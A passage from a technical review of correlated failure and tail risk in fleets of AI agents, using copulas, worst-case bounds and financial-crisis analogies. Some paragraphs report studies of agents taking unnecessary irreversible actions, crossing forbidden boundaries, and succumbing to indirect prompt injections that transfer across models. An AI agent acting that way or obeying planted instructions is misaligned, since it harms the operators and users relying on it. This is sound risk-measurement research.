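The result also depends on the form of the question. On multiple-choice science questions, 52 models were never all wrong in 130 attempts. When Chen gave 18 models the same questions without the answer options, all of them failed on 10 of 79 (12.7%). With options to choose from, at least one of many models will often guess correctly. An agent that edits files or sends payments usually has no short list to guess from, so the version without options seems closer to its work. Five language models graded the answers in that version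 by majority vote. The 12.7% rate would be 24.1% if all five had to accept an answer, and 3.8% if one were enough.

Other researchers have found that the Gaussian copula works well. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) report in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that it captures the errors of real models. For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes by 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. They fitted the copula on half the items and used it to predict the losses of committees on the other half. It explained 96.7% of the variation in those losses, compared with 84.0% when they assumed independence.

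These findings are compatible with Chen's, because Li and Hai's committees had three to nine members and Chen's gap was small for small groups. Li and Hai also tested every voting threshold, while Chen looked only at the case where all the models fail. A fitted copula therefore looks useful for a panel of five reviewers. Using the same fit for a fleet of a thousand agents would be an extrapolation, and Chen found that the fit got worse as groups grew.

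Even the Gaussian copula is far from reassuring about large groups. Turkmen and colleagues, like Li and Hai, show that if each model is right with probability $p$ above one half and the correlation is $\rho$, the chance that most of a very large group is wrong approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

Li and Hai measured an average correlation of about 0.6 between models from different families. At that correlation, if each model is right 80% of the time, the majority would be wrong in about 14% of cases, no matter how many models took part.

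### The effective number of agents

Researchers often summarise dependence as an effective number of independent agents. If $N$ agents are equally likely to fail and every pair of failures has correlation $\rho$, then by the variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the share that fails varies as much as it would among independent agents if there were only

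$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

of them. As $N$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.7 no number of agents counts as more than about 1.43.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, as traders betting on the answers to questions. Ten copies had an average error correlation of 0.70, which makes them worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. This equivalent number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 for groups of 5 to 40 copies. Between models from four families, the correlation was 0.40, and ten such agents would count as 2.2 independent forecasters. Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to training on human preferences. In one pair of otherwise matching models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

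Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two answers is better. Again, the more capable models shared more of their errors. Ten judges built from five small open models counted as 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right over 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

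Question-answering studies also find strong correlations across developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 0.83 for rough numerical estimates by 15 small models, or about 0.65 when a few extreme questions have less influence. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one of the 15 models tested was right on 98.4% of those questions, so models can rarely all fail together even when their errors strongly agree.

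The effective number describes variance, which is a poor guide to the tail. In the hundred-agent fleet where a shock with probability 0.2% makes every agent fail and each agent fails 1% of the time overall, a given pair fails together in about 0.206% of cases. The correlation between their failures is 0.20, and the effective number of agents is about 4.8. In a second hundred-agent fleet, a shock with probability 0.82% makes a random half of the agents fail while the rest do no harm. On other days, each agent fails independently with a probability of about 0.6%. Each agent again fails 1% of the time and each pair fails together in 0.206% of cases, so the two fleets have the same variance and effective number.

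A Gaussian copula can match these figures too, but not with a correlation of 0.20. Its correlation is between hidden continuous variables, and an agent fails when its variable crosses a threshold. That correlation has to be about 0.63 to reproduce the pairs here. Confusing the two correlations can cause large errors. In Chen's data, when the copula used the ordinary correlation between models' right-or-wrong scores, it predicted that all 67 models would fail together on only 0.16% of questions, instead of 2.1%.

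| How the hundred agents fail | 99% ES | 99.9% ES |
|---|---|---|
| Shock of probability 0.2% hits all of them | about 23 | 100 |
| Shock of probability 0.82% hits a random half | about 42 | 50 |
| Gaussian copula with hidden correlation 0.63 | about 37 | about 70 |

An operator would prefer the first of these fleets when judging by 99% ES, but the second when judging by 99.9% ES. No data on pairs could show which fleet the operator has. The copula overestimates the first fleet's ES at the 99% level and underestimates it at the 99.9% level, so adding a fixed safety margin wouldn't reliably correct the estimate.

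Hossain and colleagues found a similar problem in their experiments. When errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable. An operator who monitored only the effective number might therefore conclude that the fleet had become safer when it had become more dangerous.

### Hard questions and shared blind spots

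As in the repeated τ-bench trials, every model in these studies faces the same question, which matters most for copies of one model. When small models made numerical estimates, the errors of two copies were almost uncorrelated once the researchers subtracted the model's average error on that question. The copies err together because they face the same question, so copies working on unrelated tasks may share much less of their error. The measured correlations are therefore probably too high for ordinary days and more relevant to days when many agents meet the same misleading signal.

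Some joint failures happen because a question is hard, not because the models are alike. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate these two causes. For each pair of models, they measure a question's difficulty by how many of the other models fail on it. They then calculate how often the pair would fail together if only difficulty linked their failures, and give more weight to unexpected joint failures on easy questions. Among 18 models from six families, they found significantly more joint failures than difficulty explained.

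Whether agents fail together because they share a blind spot or because the task is hard affects the remedy more than the total harm. An overloaded fleet of reviewers or a ruined database does the same harm either way. But a different model may avoid a shared blind spot, while a task that every model fails calls for a person or a ban on the action. The method can also mistake a blind spot shared by all 18 models for a difficult question, because every model would fail it.

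### Wrong answers and harmful actions

Wrong answers on a benchmark are only a rough proxy for harm, because some harm happens during tasks that the benchmark counts as successes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports a safety audit that flagged 65 unsafe actions in agents' records. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents in simulated project workspaces, 68.3% of runs caused harm in a scenario with no attacker. That scenario was designed to be dangerous, so the figure isn't an estimate of everyday harm, but it measures harm directly rather than accuracy.

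Scores that only mark answers right or wrong also leave out severity, which ES depends on. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) finds that the severity of language models' errors is heavy-tailed, and that larger models make fewer small errors but a higher share of their errors are catastrophic. The second result is less secure because the relationship reverses under a different definition of the tail.

An agent's safety may also vary between tasks differently from its ability. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) argues from theory and experiments that an agent able to do an unfamiliar task can't necessarily do it safely. Two agents could therefore make unrelated mistakes on a mathematics test and still share a dangerous habit, or make related mistakes without sharing one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* tested 38 models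 without tools or the software that turns a model into an agent, so it can't show which case is more common.

The evidence closest to harmful actions suggests that these actions cluster. When Hossain and colleagues' three frontier judges chose the safer of two answers, their errors had a correlation of 0.60, slightly higher than on general questions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) finds that attacks that succeed against the most robust models often succeed against others too, much as the planted instructions in AgentDojo worked across different tasks.

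An operator can also stage some shocks and watch the result. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) did this with 16 models by running the same tasks with and without an added hazard. Agents made changes that crossed a forbidden boundary in 0.5% of runs without a hazard and in 24.5% of runs with one particular hazard.

Suppose a hundred agents behave like this, each doing one task a day, with a loss of 1 for each forbidden change. If they all meet the hazard on the same 1% of days and otherwise act independently, the fleet's 99% ES is 24.5. An operator who used only records from ordinary days would estimate it at about 3.2. A staged test would correct most of this error in days instead of years. It would also show directly how many agents fail together, so the operator wouldn't have to infer this from pairs of agents.

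The test can't show how often the hazard will occur in real use. If the hazard doesn't occur in $n$ days, and days are independent, the operator can be 95% confident only that its daily probability is below about $3/n$. After 250 days without the hazard, that upper limit is 1.2%. The fleet's 99% ES would be about 26 if the hazard were that common and about 3.2 if it never occurred, and the 250 days are consistent with both.

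## What can be guaranteed when the dependence is unknown?

Some limits on joint harm hold for every possible dependence between the agents, so an operator can rely on them without estimating the joint tail.

### Bounds from failure rates alone

The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds use only how often each agent succeeds. If agent $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ and there are $n$ agents, then

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i p_i - (n-1)\Big) \ \le\ P(\text{all succeed}) \ \le\ \min_i p_i .$$

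The upper bound holds because the agents can't all succeed more often than the least reliable one does. The lower bound comes from applying the union bound to the agents' failures. Each bound is exact for some joint distribution, so tightening either one requires information about how the failures coincide.

For the hundred agents that each fail on 1% of days, the probability that none fails on a given day is at least $99 - 99 = 0$ and at most 99%. It is 0 if the agents take turns failing, so that exactly one fails every day. It is 99% if a common shock makes them all fail on the same days. If they fail independently, it is 36.6%.

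The range for value-at-risk (VaR) is just as wide. Suppose that with probability 1/99, 99 of the hundred agents fail, with the one that escapes chosen at random, and that otherwise none fails. Each agent then fails with probability

$$\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{99}{100} = \frac{1}{100},$$

as before, so its 99% VaR is still 0. But the fleet loses 99 with probability 1.01%, which is just over 1%, so its 99% VaR is 99. It can't be 100, because all hundred agents would then have to fail together more than 1% of the time, and each agent fails only 1% of the time.

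Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, derive the general rule for loans that either default or don't. If each of $n$ agents fails with probability $q$, the expected number of failures is $nq$. For the VaR at level $\alpha$ to be $k$, the probability that at least $k$ agents fail must be above $1-\alpha$. This alone contributes more than $k(1-\alpha)$ to the expected number, so $k$ must be below $nq/(1-\alpha)$. The worst-case VaR is the largest whole number below that bound, as long as the fleet has that many agents. With a hundred loans and a default rate of 0.3%, the worst-case 99% VaR is 29, compared with 2 under independence.

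The worst-case 99% expected shortfall (ES) of the hundred agents' combined loss is 100, the sum of their separate ES values. ES is subadditive, so it can't exceed this sum, and it equals the sum under the common shock. An operator who knows only the agents' individual loss distributions therefore can't guarantee a lower value.

The operator can still lower the guaranteed bound by making the agents more reliable. If each agent fails 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, the worst-case 99% ES over all forms of dependence falls from 100 to 10, but the worst-case 99.9% ES stays at 100.

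### The worst case for losses of different sizes

Worst-case VaR is harder to calculate when losses vary in size, because perfect correlation usually isn't the worst case. Suppose three agents have their worst 1% of cases at the same time, and in those cases each loses 1, 2 or 3 thousand dollars with equal probability. If their losses rise and fall together, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, and the VaR just above the 99% level is the smallest of these, 3. If the three agents instead lose (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) or (3, 1, 2), the total is always 6 and the VaR doubles. The ES is 6 either way. The worst arrangement for VaR spreads the harm evenly over the tail, which makes the smallest total in the tail as large as possible.

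Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf introduced the rearrangement algorithm to financial risk management in *Model uncertainty and VaR aggregation* (2013) to search for such arrangements. The algorithm starts with a table that has one column for each source of loss and one row for each case in the tail. It reorders one column so that the largest entry is in the row where the other columns have the smallest total, the second largest is in the row with the next smallest total, and so on. It then does the same for each of the other columns, and keeps cycling through the columns until nothing changes. The smallest row total is an estimate of the worst-case VaR.

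The algorithm can stop too early. If the three agents' columns all start in the order 1, 2, 3, reordering the first column gives totals of 5, 6 and 7. For each remaining column, the other two then add up to 4 in every row, so the algorithm changes nothing and reports 5 instead of 6. Shuffling the columns at the start makes this less likely. *The Rearrangement Algorithm project*, a website for users of the method, lists a proof of convergence as an open problem, and *Improved Algorithms for Computing Worst Value-at-Risk* (2015) describes further numerical difficulties and an adaptive version. For losses of certain shapes, *Extended Convolution Bounds on the Fréchet Problem* (2025) gives exact formulas instead.

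For a large fleet, adding up the agents' ES values gives nearly the same answer as the algorithm, with much less work. *Extreme Negative Dependence and Risk Aggregation* (2014) shows that, as the number of similar risks grows, the worst-case VaR per risk approaches the ES of a single risk. The two figures are already close for the hundred agents, at 99 and 100.

### Two copies of one model on the same missions

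These bounds allow for dependence far stronger than most operators would expect. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured the dependence between two agents when one hands its work to the other. They ran 18,000 retail and financial missions, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B, a mid-sized open model, and each of three choices of second agent was used in 6,000 missions. Ordinary code, not a language model, checked whether each agent had obeyed every strict rule of its task.

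| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both, if independent | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | about 780 |
| Another model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | about 130 |
| Another model, another vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | about 110 |

With two copies of one model, both failed on 90% of the missions on which either did. The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the same odds when the first has succeeded. Bhardwaj and colleagues use it because the second model from the same vendor, Ministral 8B, is weaker and fails more often by itself, and the odds ratio allows for this. They disclose that they chose it after seeing the data, but the main comparison between sharing and not sharing a model also holds on the statistic they had registered beforehand.

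Changing the model reduced the association significantly, and also changing the vendor had no significant further effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same effect of changing the model in two smaller experiments where the agents never saw each other's work, so the handoff can't explain all of it. The effect of changing the vendor was inconsistent in those experiments. In one of them, the association between two copies of the same model stayed the same when a third agent changed, which suggests that the change of model caused the drop.

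The practical gain from a second model was small, though. The odds ratio fell by a factor of seven, but the share of missions on which both agents failed fell only from 36.3% to 33.1%. One likely reason is that the missions came from just six generators, and some kinds of task may be too hard for most mid-sized models.

Failures this common are also unlike the rare ones that dominate a fleet's tail risk. A smaller test with a much stronger first agent, running Grok 4.5, comes closer to the rare case. The first agent failed on 1.7% of 1,901 missions and the second on 5.9%. If these failures were independent, both agents would have failed on about 0.1% of missions. Both failed on 1.7%, because the second agent failed every time the first one did. There were only 33 joint failures, and many of them may have happened because the first agent handed bad work to the second.

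The danger of assuming independence depends on what the operator is calculating. If a job needs both agents to succeed, positive dependence helps. The two copies both succeeded on 59.7% of missions, while independence predicts 38.1%. But if the second agent is meant to catch the first one's mistakes, assuming independence makes the pair look much safer than it is.

### How a fitted model can get worse with more data

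An operator who does not assume that agents fail independently might fit a dependence model, such as a Gaussian copula with one correlation for all pairs, and report a lower confidence bound on the chance that all agents succeed. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if the model overestimates this chance, the bound becomes less trustworthy as data accumulate.

Let $R$ be the true chance that all agents succeed and $R_F$ the chance according to the best-fitting model, and suppose $R_F > R$. The operator subtracts a safety margin from the estimate of $R_F$ to allow for sampling error. With $n$ observations, the margin shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, but the gap $R_F - R$ comes from the choice of model and doesn't shrink. As $n$ grows, the margin becomes smaller than the gap, and the probability that the reported bound is at or below $R$, as a valid bound must be, goes to zero.

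In one example, three agents each succeed 60% of the time, and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. A Gaussian copula that matches these figures puts the chance that all three succeed at 39.2%. But the same figures also fit a distribution in which all three succeed 33.0% of the time, all three fail 26.5% of the time, and each pair succeeds without the third agent 13.5% of the time. Data on single agents and pairs can't distinguish the two distributions.

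Bhardwaj and colleagues drew samples from each distribution and computed a bound that should be valid 95% of the time:

| Observations | Valid when the copula is right | Valid when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

The theorem doesn't show that fitted models are usually misleading, because the second distribution was constructed to be as unfavourable as the pair data allow, and a copula that erred on the pessimistic side would give a safe bound. But fitted copulas can underestimate the risk in practice. In Josef Chen's test of 67 language models, all of them failed together more than twice as often as copulas fitted to pairs predicted, and more questions of the same kind wouldn't have closed that gap.

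### The worst distribution that fits the measurements

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose considering every joint distribution consistent with the measurements and reporting the worst one, instead of choosing a dependence model.

For $m$ agents there are $2^m$ patterns of success and failure, and each pattern $c$ has an unknown probability $x_c$. The operator measures how often certain groups $S$ of agents all succeed on the same mission, and computes a confidence interval from $a_S$ to $b_S$ for each group. The guaranteed reliability is the solution of a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints:

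$$\min_x\ x_{\text{all succeed}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad a_S \le \sum_{c:\ \text{all of } S \text{ succeed}} x_c \le b_S \ \text{ for each } S,\qquad \sum_c x_c = 1,\quad x_c \ge 0 .$$

If the intervals' error probabilities sum to 5%, the union bound ensures that all the intervals contain their true values with at least 95% probability. When they do, the true distribution is one of the candidates, so the minimum can't be higher than the true reliability.

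If the measurements are exact, one can calculate the guaranteed reliability of the three agents by hand. Agent 1 succeeds in 60% of cases. Agents 2 and 3 each succeed together with agent 1 in 46.5% of all cases, so all three must succeed in at least $46.5 + 46.5 - 60 = 33.0$% of cases. With only the individual success rates, the guaranteed reliability would be 0, because $3 \times 60\%$ is less than 200%.

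Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the program to four copies of one model on 717 missions. The ten success rates for single agents and pairs guaranteed a reliability of at least 0.2455. Adding the rates for the four groups of three raised this to 0.4116. The observed rate at which all four succeeded was 0.5328. Most of the remaining difference is due to sampling error, since the fourteen rates would put the reliability between 0.527 and 0.534 if they were exact.

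These four agents had all worked on the same missions, so the operator could have counted how often all four succeeded. That count gives an ordinary 95% lower limit of about 0.50, which is higher than the linear program's. The linear program is useful when testers can run small groups but not the whole system, as is usual with a large fleet.

### From four agents to a hundred

The number of unknowns doubles with each additional agent, from 16 patterns for four agents to about $10^{15}$ for fifty. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a system of fifty agents too large to certify as a whole. They suggest certifying parts of it separately and combining the results, with an unknown loss of precision.

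If every failure does the same harm, a bound on joint harm can avoid this growth, because only the number of failures matters. The hundred agents have about $10^{30}$ patterns of failure but only 101 possible totals. Fontana and colleagues use this for loans. For a hundred similar borrowers, any distribution of the number of defaults with the right mean is possible, because one can draw a number from that distribution and then pick that many borrowers at random.

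Pair data can then give a useful guarantee. Suppose each agent fails 1% of the time and each pair fails together 0.206% of the time, as in the two fleets that had the same effective number of agents but different tails. There are 9,900 ordered pairs, so

$$E[L(L-1)] = 9{,}900 \times 0.00206 \approx 20.4 .$$

Let $e$ be the fleet's 99% ES. Because $L(L-1)$ is convex, its average over the worst 1% of cases is at least $e(e-1)$. Hence $0.01\,e(e-1) \le 20.4$, so $e$ is at most about 46. A similar argument shows that $e$ is at least about 21. The two fleets had ES values of about 23 and 42, so fleets with the same pairwise behavior can differ across nearly this whole range. Still, an operator who knew the pair rate could reserve 46 instead of 100 without assuming a copula.

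In other cases, the bounds are wider. For a hundred loans with a default rate of 1.7% and a correlation of one half, Fontana and colleagues find that the 99% VaR can be anything from 1 to 93 defaults. Under a standard credit model, it is 57.

The benefit disappears further into the tail. The pair rate of 0.206% allows all hundred agents to fail together 0.2% of the time, so the worst-case ES at the 99.8% level is 100 again, the same as without the pair data. *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (De Vecchi, Nendel and Vanduffel, 2026) proves a general version of this. The result covers all joint distributions that keep the individual loss distributions and stay within a small distance of a reference model. However small that distance is, there is a confidence level beyond which the worst case is the same as with no information about dependence. The worst-case distribution follows the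 reference model except in a rare event where all the losses are extreme together.

Such an event barely affects ordinary measures of dependence. If each agent fails 1% of the time, an event with a probability of 0.1% that makes all of them fail adds only about 0.1 to the correlation between any two. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) gives the example of a thousand borrowers with a default rate of 1% and correlations below 0.1. The worst-case VaR is 50 times what someone would estimate before seeing the once-in-a-thousand-years event. De Vecchi and colleagues argue that, without enough data from the tail, there is no good reason to exclude such a distribution, even if it seems contrived. It is even harder to dismiss as contrived for agents that share a model, because a faulty update that leaves ordinary days unaffected would produce this kind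 of distribution.

### Events outside the sample

The linear program does allow for rare events that didn't occur during the measurements, because its confidence intervals are wide enough to include them. With little data, the intervals are so wide that the guarantee is useless. If a pair of agents never fails together in 250 days, the 95% upper limit on its joint failure rate is about 1.2%. Each agent's 1% failure rate already caps the joint rate at 1%, so the pair data add nothing and the operator still has to reserve 100. Lowering the limit to 0.2% would take about 1,500 days without a joint failure of that pair, and more if the operator wanted the limits for many pairs to hold at once.

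Running more missions each day helps only if the missions are independent. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) tested models that had to report the hazard codes of chemical substances. If two of the models had failed independently, both would be expected to fail in about three runs, but this never happened. However, one model's failures all came from one of the seven substances, and the other's came from three. If the substances each model failed on were chosen at random, the two models would have none in common with probability 4/7, so the many runs provided hardly any evidence about dependence.

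Bhardwaj and colleagues checked for dependence between successive missions and found little. Assuming a sample one third smaller lowered their guarantees by at most 2.7 percentage points. But they ran the entire campaign within about four hours on one day. An event that affects every mission on one day in a thousand would almost certainly not have occurred in that time. The confidence intervals don't allow for such an event because they treat the missions as independent draws.

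The guarantee also limits only how often agents fail, not how much harm they do. A reliability of at least 0.4116 means something could go wrong on up to 59% of missions, and a single failure could cost ten dollars or ten million. To limit joint harm, an operator also needs a ceiling on each agent's loss. Even with those ceilings, a limit on how often anything fails lowers the worst-case 99% ES only if that limit is below 1%. With a limit of 59%, the fleet could still lose the full sum of the ceilings in every one of the worst 1% of cases.

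Conditions can also change after the measurements. Bhardwaj and colleagues restrict each guarantee to the model versions, mix of missions and arrangement of agents under which they measured it, so a model update invalidates it. They also provide a test that an operator can monitor continuously to check whether the system succeeds more often than some rate, such as 80%. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on the success of each mission. For example, a success might multiply the stake by 1.125 and a failure halve it, so that the stake doesn't grow on average if the system succeeds exactly 80% of the time. The operator certifies the system if the stake ever reaches 20. If the chance of success, given everything so far, never exceeds 80%, the probability of certifying the system is at most 5%, no matter how the agents depend on one another or when the operator stops.

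The test measures the outcome of the whole system directly, so it needs neither a copula nor data on groups. But a system that has passed keeps its certificate even if it later fails. In a trial of the software, Bhardwaj and colleagues fed a certified system 340 failures in a row, and it remained certified. This is correct for a test of whether the success rate was ever above 80%, but an operator needs a separate alarm to tell whether the rate is still above 80%.

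## Do agents and limits change each other's behaviour?

A system that passed its tests can fail later because its agents have changed their behaviour, possibly in response to a limit. The measures described so far take the distribution of harm as given and calculate how large a budget it needs. This is safe only if agents act the same way whatever limits they face and whatever other agents do. Banks and funds respond to both, and early experiments suggest that AI agents do too.

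### Risk limits that make everyone sell

In *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013) use "endogenous risk" to mean the risk that a financial system adds to the risk from outside news. They compare it to the swaying of London's Millennium Bridge, which moved a little in the wind until pedestrians all adjusted their stance at the same moment and made it sway violently.

In their model, banks move in step because no bank's VaR may exceed its capital. A bank can therefore hold assets worth at most its capital divided by the VaR of one dollar of assets. A bank with capital of 10 and a VaR of 10 cents per dollar can hold assets of 100. If prices fall by 2%, its assets are worth 98 and its capital is 8, so it can hold only 80 and has to sell 18. If the fall also raises the measured VaR to 12.5 cents per dollar, it can hold only 64 and has to sell 34. One bank could sell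 this much without much effect on prices, but when every bank has the same limit, their sales push prices down again and force more sales.

Danielsson and colleagues assume that the banks don't mind risk, so any feedback in the model comes from the limit. When banks have plenty of capital, they absorb shocks, and prices vary less than they would from the news alone. When capital runs low, volatility rises far above what the news alone would cause, and unrelated assets start to fall together because the same banks are selling them. In an earlier simulation, *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2004) also found lower average prices and higher volatility with a VaR limit than without one.

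Replacing VaR with ES would not break this loop. For normally distributed losses, both are fixed multiples of volatility, so a limit on either forces sales when volatility rises. The subadditivity of ES doesn't stop limits from changing the risks they are meant to bound.

The feedback loop also makes the joint tail harder to estimate. Danielsson and colleagues suggest that ignoring the feedback is fairly harmless on perhaps 99.9% of trading days, but financial stability depends on the remaining days. A risk model fitted to calm days describes banks whose limits weren't binding. Danielsson and colleagues' model is only roughly calibrated, so it is better evidence for the feedback mechanism than for the size of its effect.

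### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Something similar seems to have happened in August 2007 to hedge funds that traded by computer model. Many of them bought some shares and sold others short in equal amounts, so that market-wide movements would largely cancel out. In the second week of August, several of the most consistently profitable funds reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far. The American stock market had risen on the first two days of the losses. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which suggests that the old standard deviation no longer applied.

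Khandani and Lo (2007) couldn't see the funds' positions, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy that buys yesterday's losing shares and sells yesterday's winners. With eight-to-one leverage, it lost 4.64% on Tuesday, 11.33% on Wednesday and 11.43% on Thursday, then gained 23.67% on Friday.

They infer that someone liquidated one or more large portfolios in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Other funds held similar positions because they had found the same patterns in the same data and often used the same commercial risk software. The sales caused losses at those funds. They then cut their own positions, either by choice or because their lenders' limits required it, which caused more losses.

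Cutting risk was also expensive for each fund. A fund that kept its positions all week lost 1.7%, based on the sum of its simulated daily returns. A fund that halved its positions before trading began on Thursday and kept them at that size lost about 7.8%, and one that halved them after Thursday's close lost about 13.6%.

The funds had also increased their leverage in response to earlier calm and competition. The strategy's average daily return had shrunk from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007, so a fund needed leverage of almost nine to one, instead of two to one, to match its 1998 return. An operator could similarly deploy more AI agents whenever the measured risk of each one falls.

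Khandani and Lo call their account tentative. Khandani and Lo (2011) later used transaction data and added another cause, which was that market makers temporarily withdrew capital they normally put at risk. The funds' own risk cuts were therefore probably not the only cause.

### AI advisers with the same risk controls

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates what might happen if AI agents managed the savings of millions of people. Each client's agent uses one of a few foundation models to assess 20 large American shares, and adjusts the client's portfolio accordingly. Separately, automatic controls check the portfolio every day. Half of the agents sell when volatility rises above a target, and 30% halve their client's holdings after a loss of 15%. The agents' net orders move prices, which can trigger more of the controls. Kohli based the share returns on data from 1990 to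 2022, and the model providers' market shares on actual chatbot use, where one provider had 80.5%.

Kohli's main measure, synchronised liquidation at risk, is the five-day market fall caused by the agents' own trading that is exceeded in only 1% of cases. It was about 1.4% when agents managed 5% of the market and about 2.2% when they managed 15%. This was roughly one and a half to two times as large as for older automated advisers that had identical views but reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates.

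Kohli then tried several remedies, with agents managing 5% of the market:

| Change | Effect on tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% (no measurable effect) |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Giving the risk controls different settings | −52% |
| Capping the agents' daily trading when it surges | −35% |
| The last three together | −63% |

Spreading clients over more providers fails because an agent that likes one share usually sells another to buy it. Agents with the same view therefore crowd into the same shares but don't sell the market as a whole. The risk controls do cause market-wide selling, because they all respond to the same volatility and so make many agents reduce their total holdings at once. The cap on trading works partly because it reacts to orders, which avoids the delay that made a circuit breaker nearly useless in Mohammadi's purchasing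 simulation, where losses became visible too late.

Shared models do increase the damage from one compromised provider. When Kohli fed false pessimism to the provider with 80% of clients, the agents pushed the market down by 1.05%. The same attack on one of ten equal providers pushed it down by 0.19%. When the false signal reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% to 1.3%, however clients were divided. This agrees with Nagaraj and Lee's common-shock floor, and it suggests that adding a second provider would do little to reduce the harm from a false signal that reaches both.

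Kohli also attributes crowding in individual shares to shared models, but the evidence for this is weaker. Making agents' views more personal reduced the crowding by 10% to 15%. Moving from one dominant provider to ten equal ones reduced it by 5% when agents traded strongly on their views. When they traded more cautiously, the reduction was 1%, which is within the margin of error.

Kohli's results also suggest caution in using the effective number of agents to predict risk. At current consumer market shares, the clients' views are equivalent to those of only about two independent investors, and even perfect diversity of providers would raise this number to only 3.5. Yet in 240 simulated economies with varied settings, provider concentration did not help predict tail liquidation. An index based on the agents' total trading, the market's volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained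 56% of the variation in tail liquidation across economies held back for testing.

The agents in this simulation follow fixed rules and are not language models. Kohli built in the controls that respond to common volatility, so they make the agents sell together, as expected, and nobody knows how many real advisers will use such controls. The comparison between remedies is more informative, as is a test that replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the fast crash of 2020 by 8.6 percentage points but not the slower fall of 2008, because they had sold early and bought back before the bottom.

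Outside finance, agents don't put pressure on each other through a market price, but they can do so through another shared resource. Suppose each of a hundred coding agents has twenty open tasks and hands them to human reviewers when its error rate passes 5%. If a bad software update pushes all the agents past 5% in the same hour, the reviewers receive 2,000 tasks at once. If the thresholds instead ranged from 3% to 7% and the error rates rose gradually, the tasks would arrive in stages.

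The Bank of England is looking into agents that act alike. According to its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, the Financial Policy Committee expected the risks from AI to increase, potentially rapidly, as financial firms deploy more advanced systems, and asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. A parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. In a letter described in Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), the Bank rejected this and said it was running scenario analyses and simulations. The tests will focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). If Kohli is right, the tests need to vary the risk controls as well as the models, because varying only the models could miss the main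 cause of market-wide selling.

### Agents that react to one another

Kohli's agents affect one another only through prices. Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that respond directly to what other agents do, for example by escalating a dispute because others have escalated theirs. They add one term to their model of an agent's harm:

$$L_i = a_i M S + \lambda \bar L_{-i} + \xi_i ,$$

where $\bar L_{-i}$ is the average harm of the other agents and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how much of it agent $i$ passes on in its own behaviour. Averaging over the fleet and solving for the average harm gives

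$$\bar L = \frac{\text{average harm without reactions}}{1-\lambda} .$$

One unit of harm prompts $\lambda$ more, which prompts $\lambda^2$ more, and so on, for a total of $1/(1-\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the average harm doubles, and with $\lambda = 0.9$ it increases tenfold.

A constant $\lambda$ multiplies any common risk the fleet already has but doesn't create new common risk. Without a common shock, the agents' own errors still average out in a large fleet, so the average harm is higher but steady. The average harm stops being steady if agents defer more to one another under stress.

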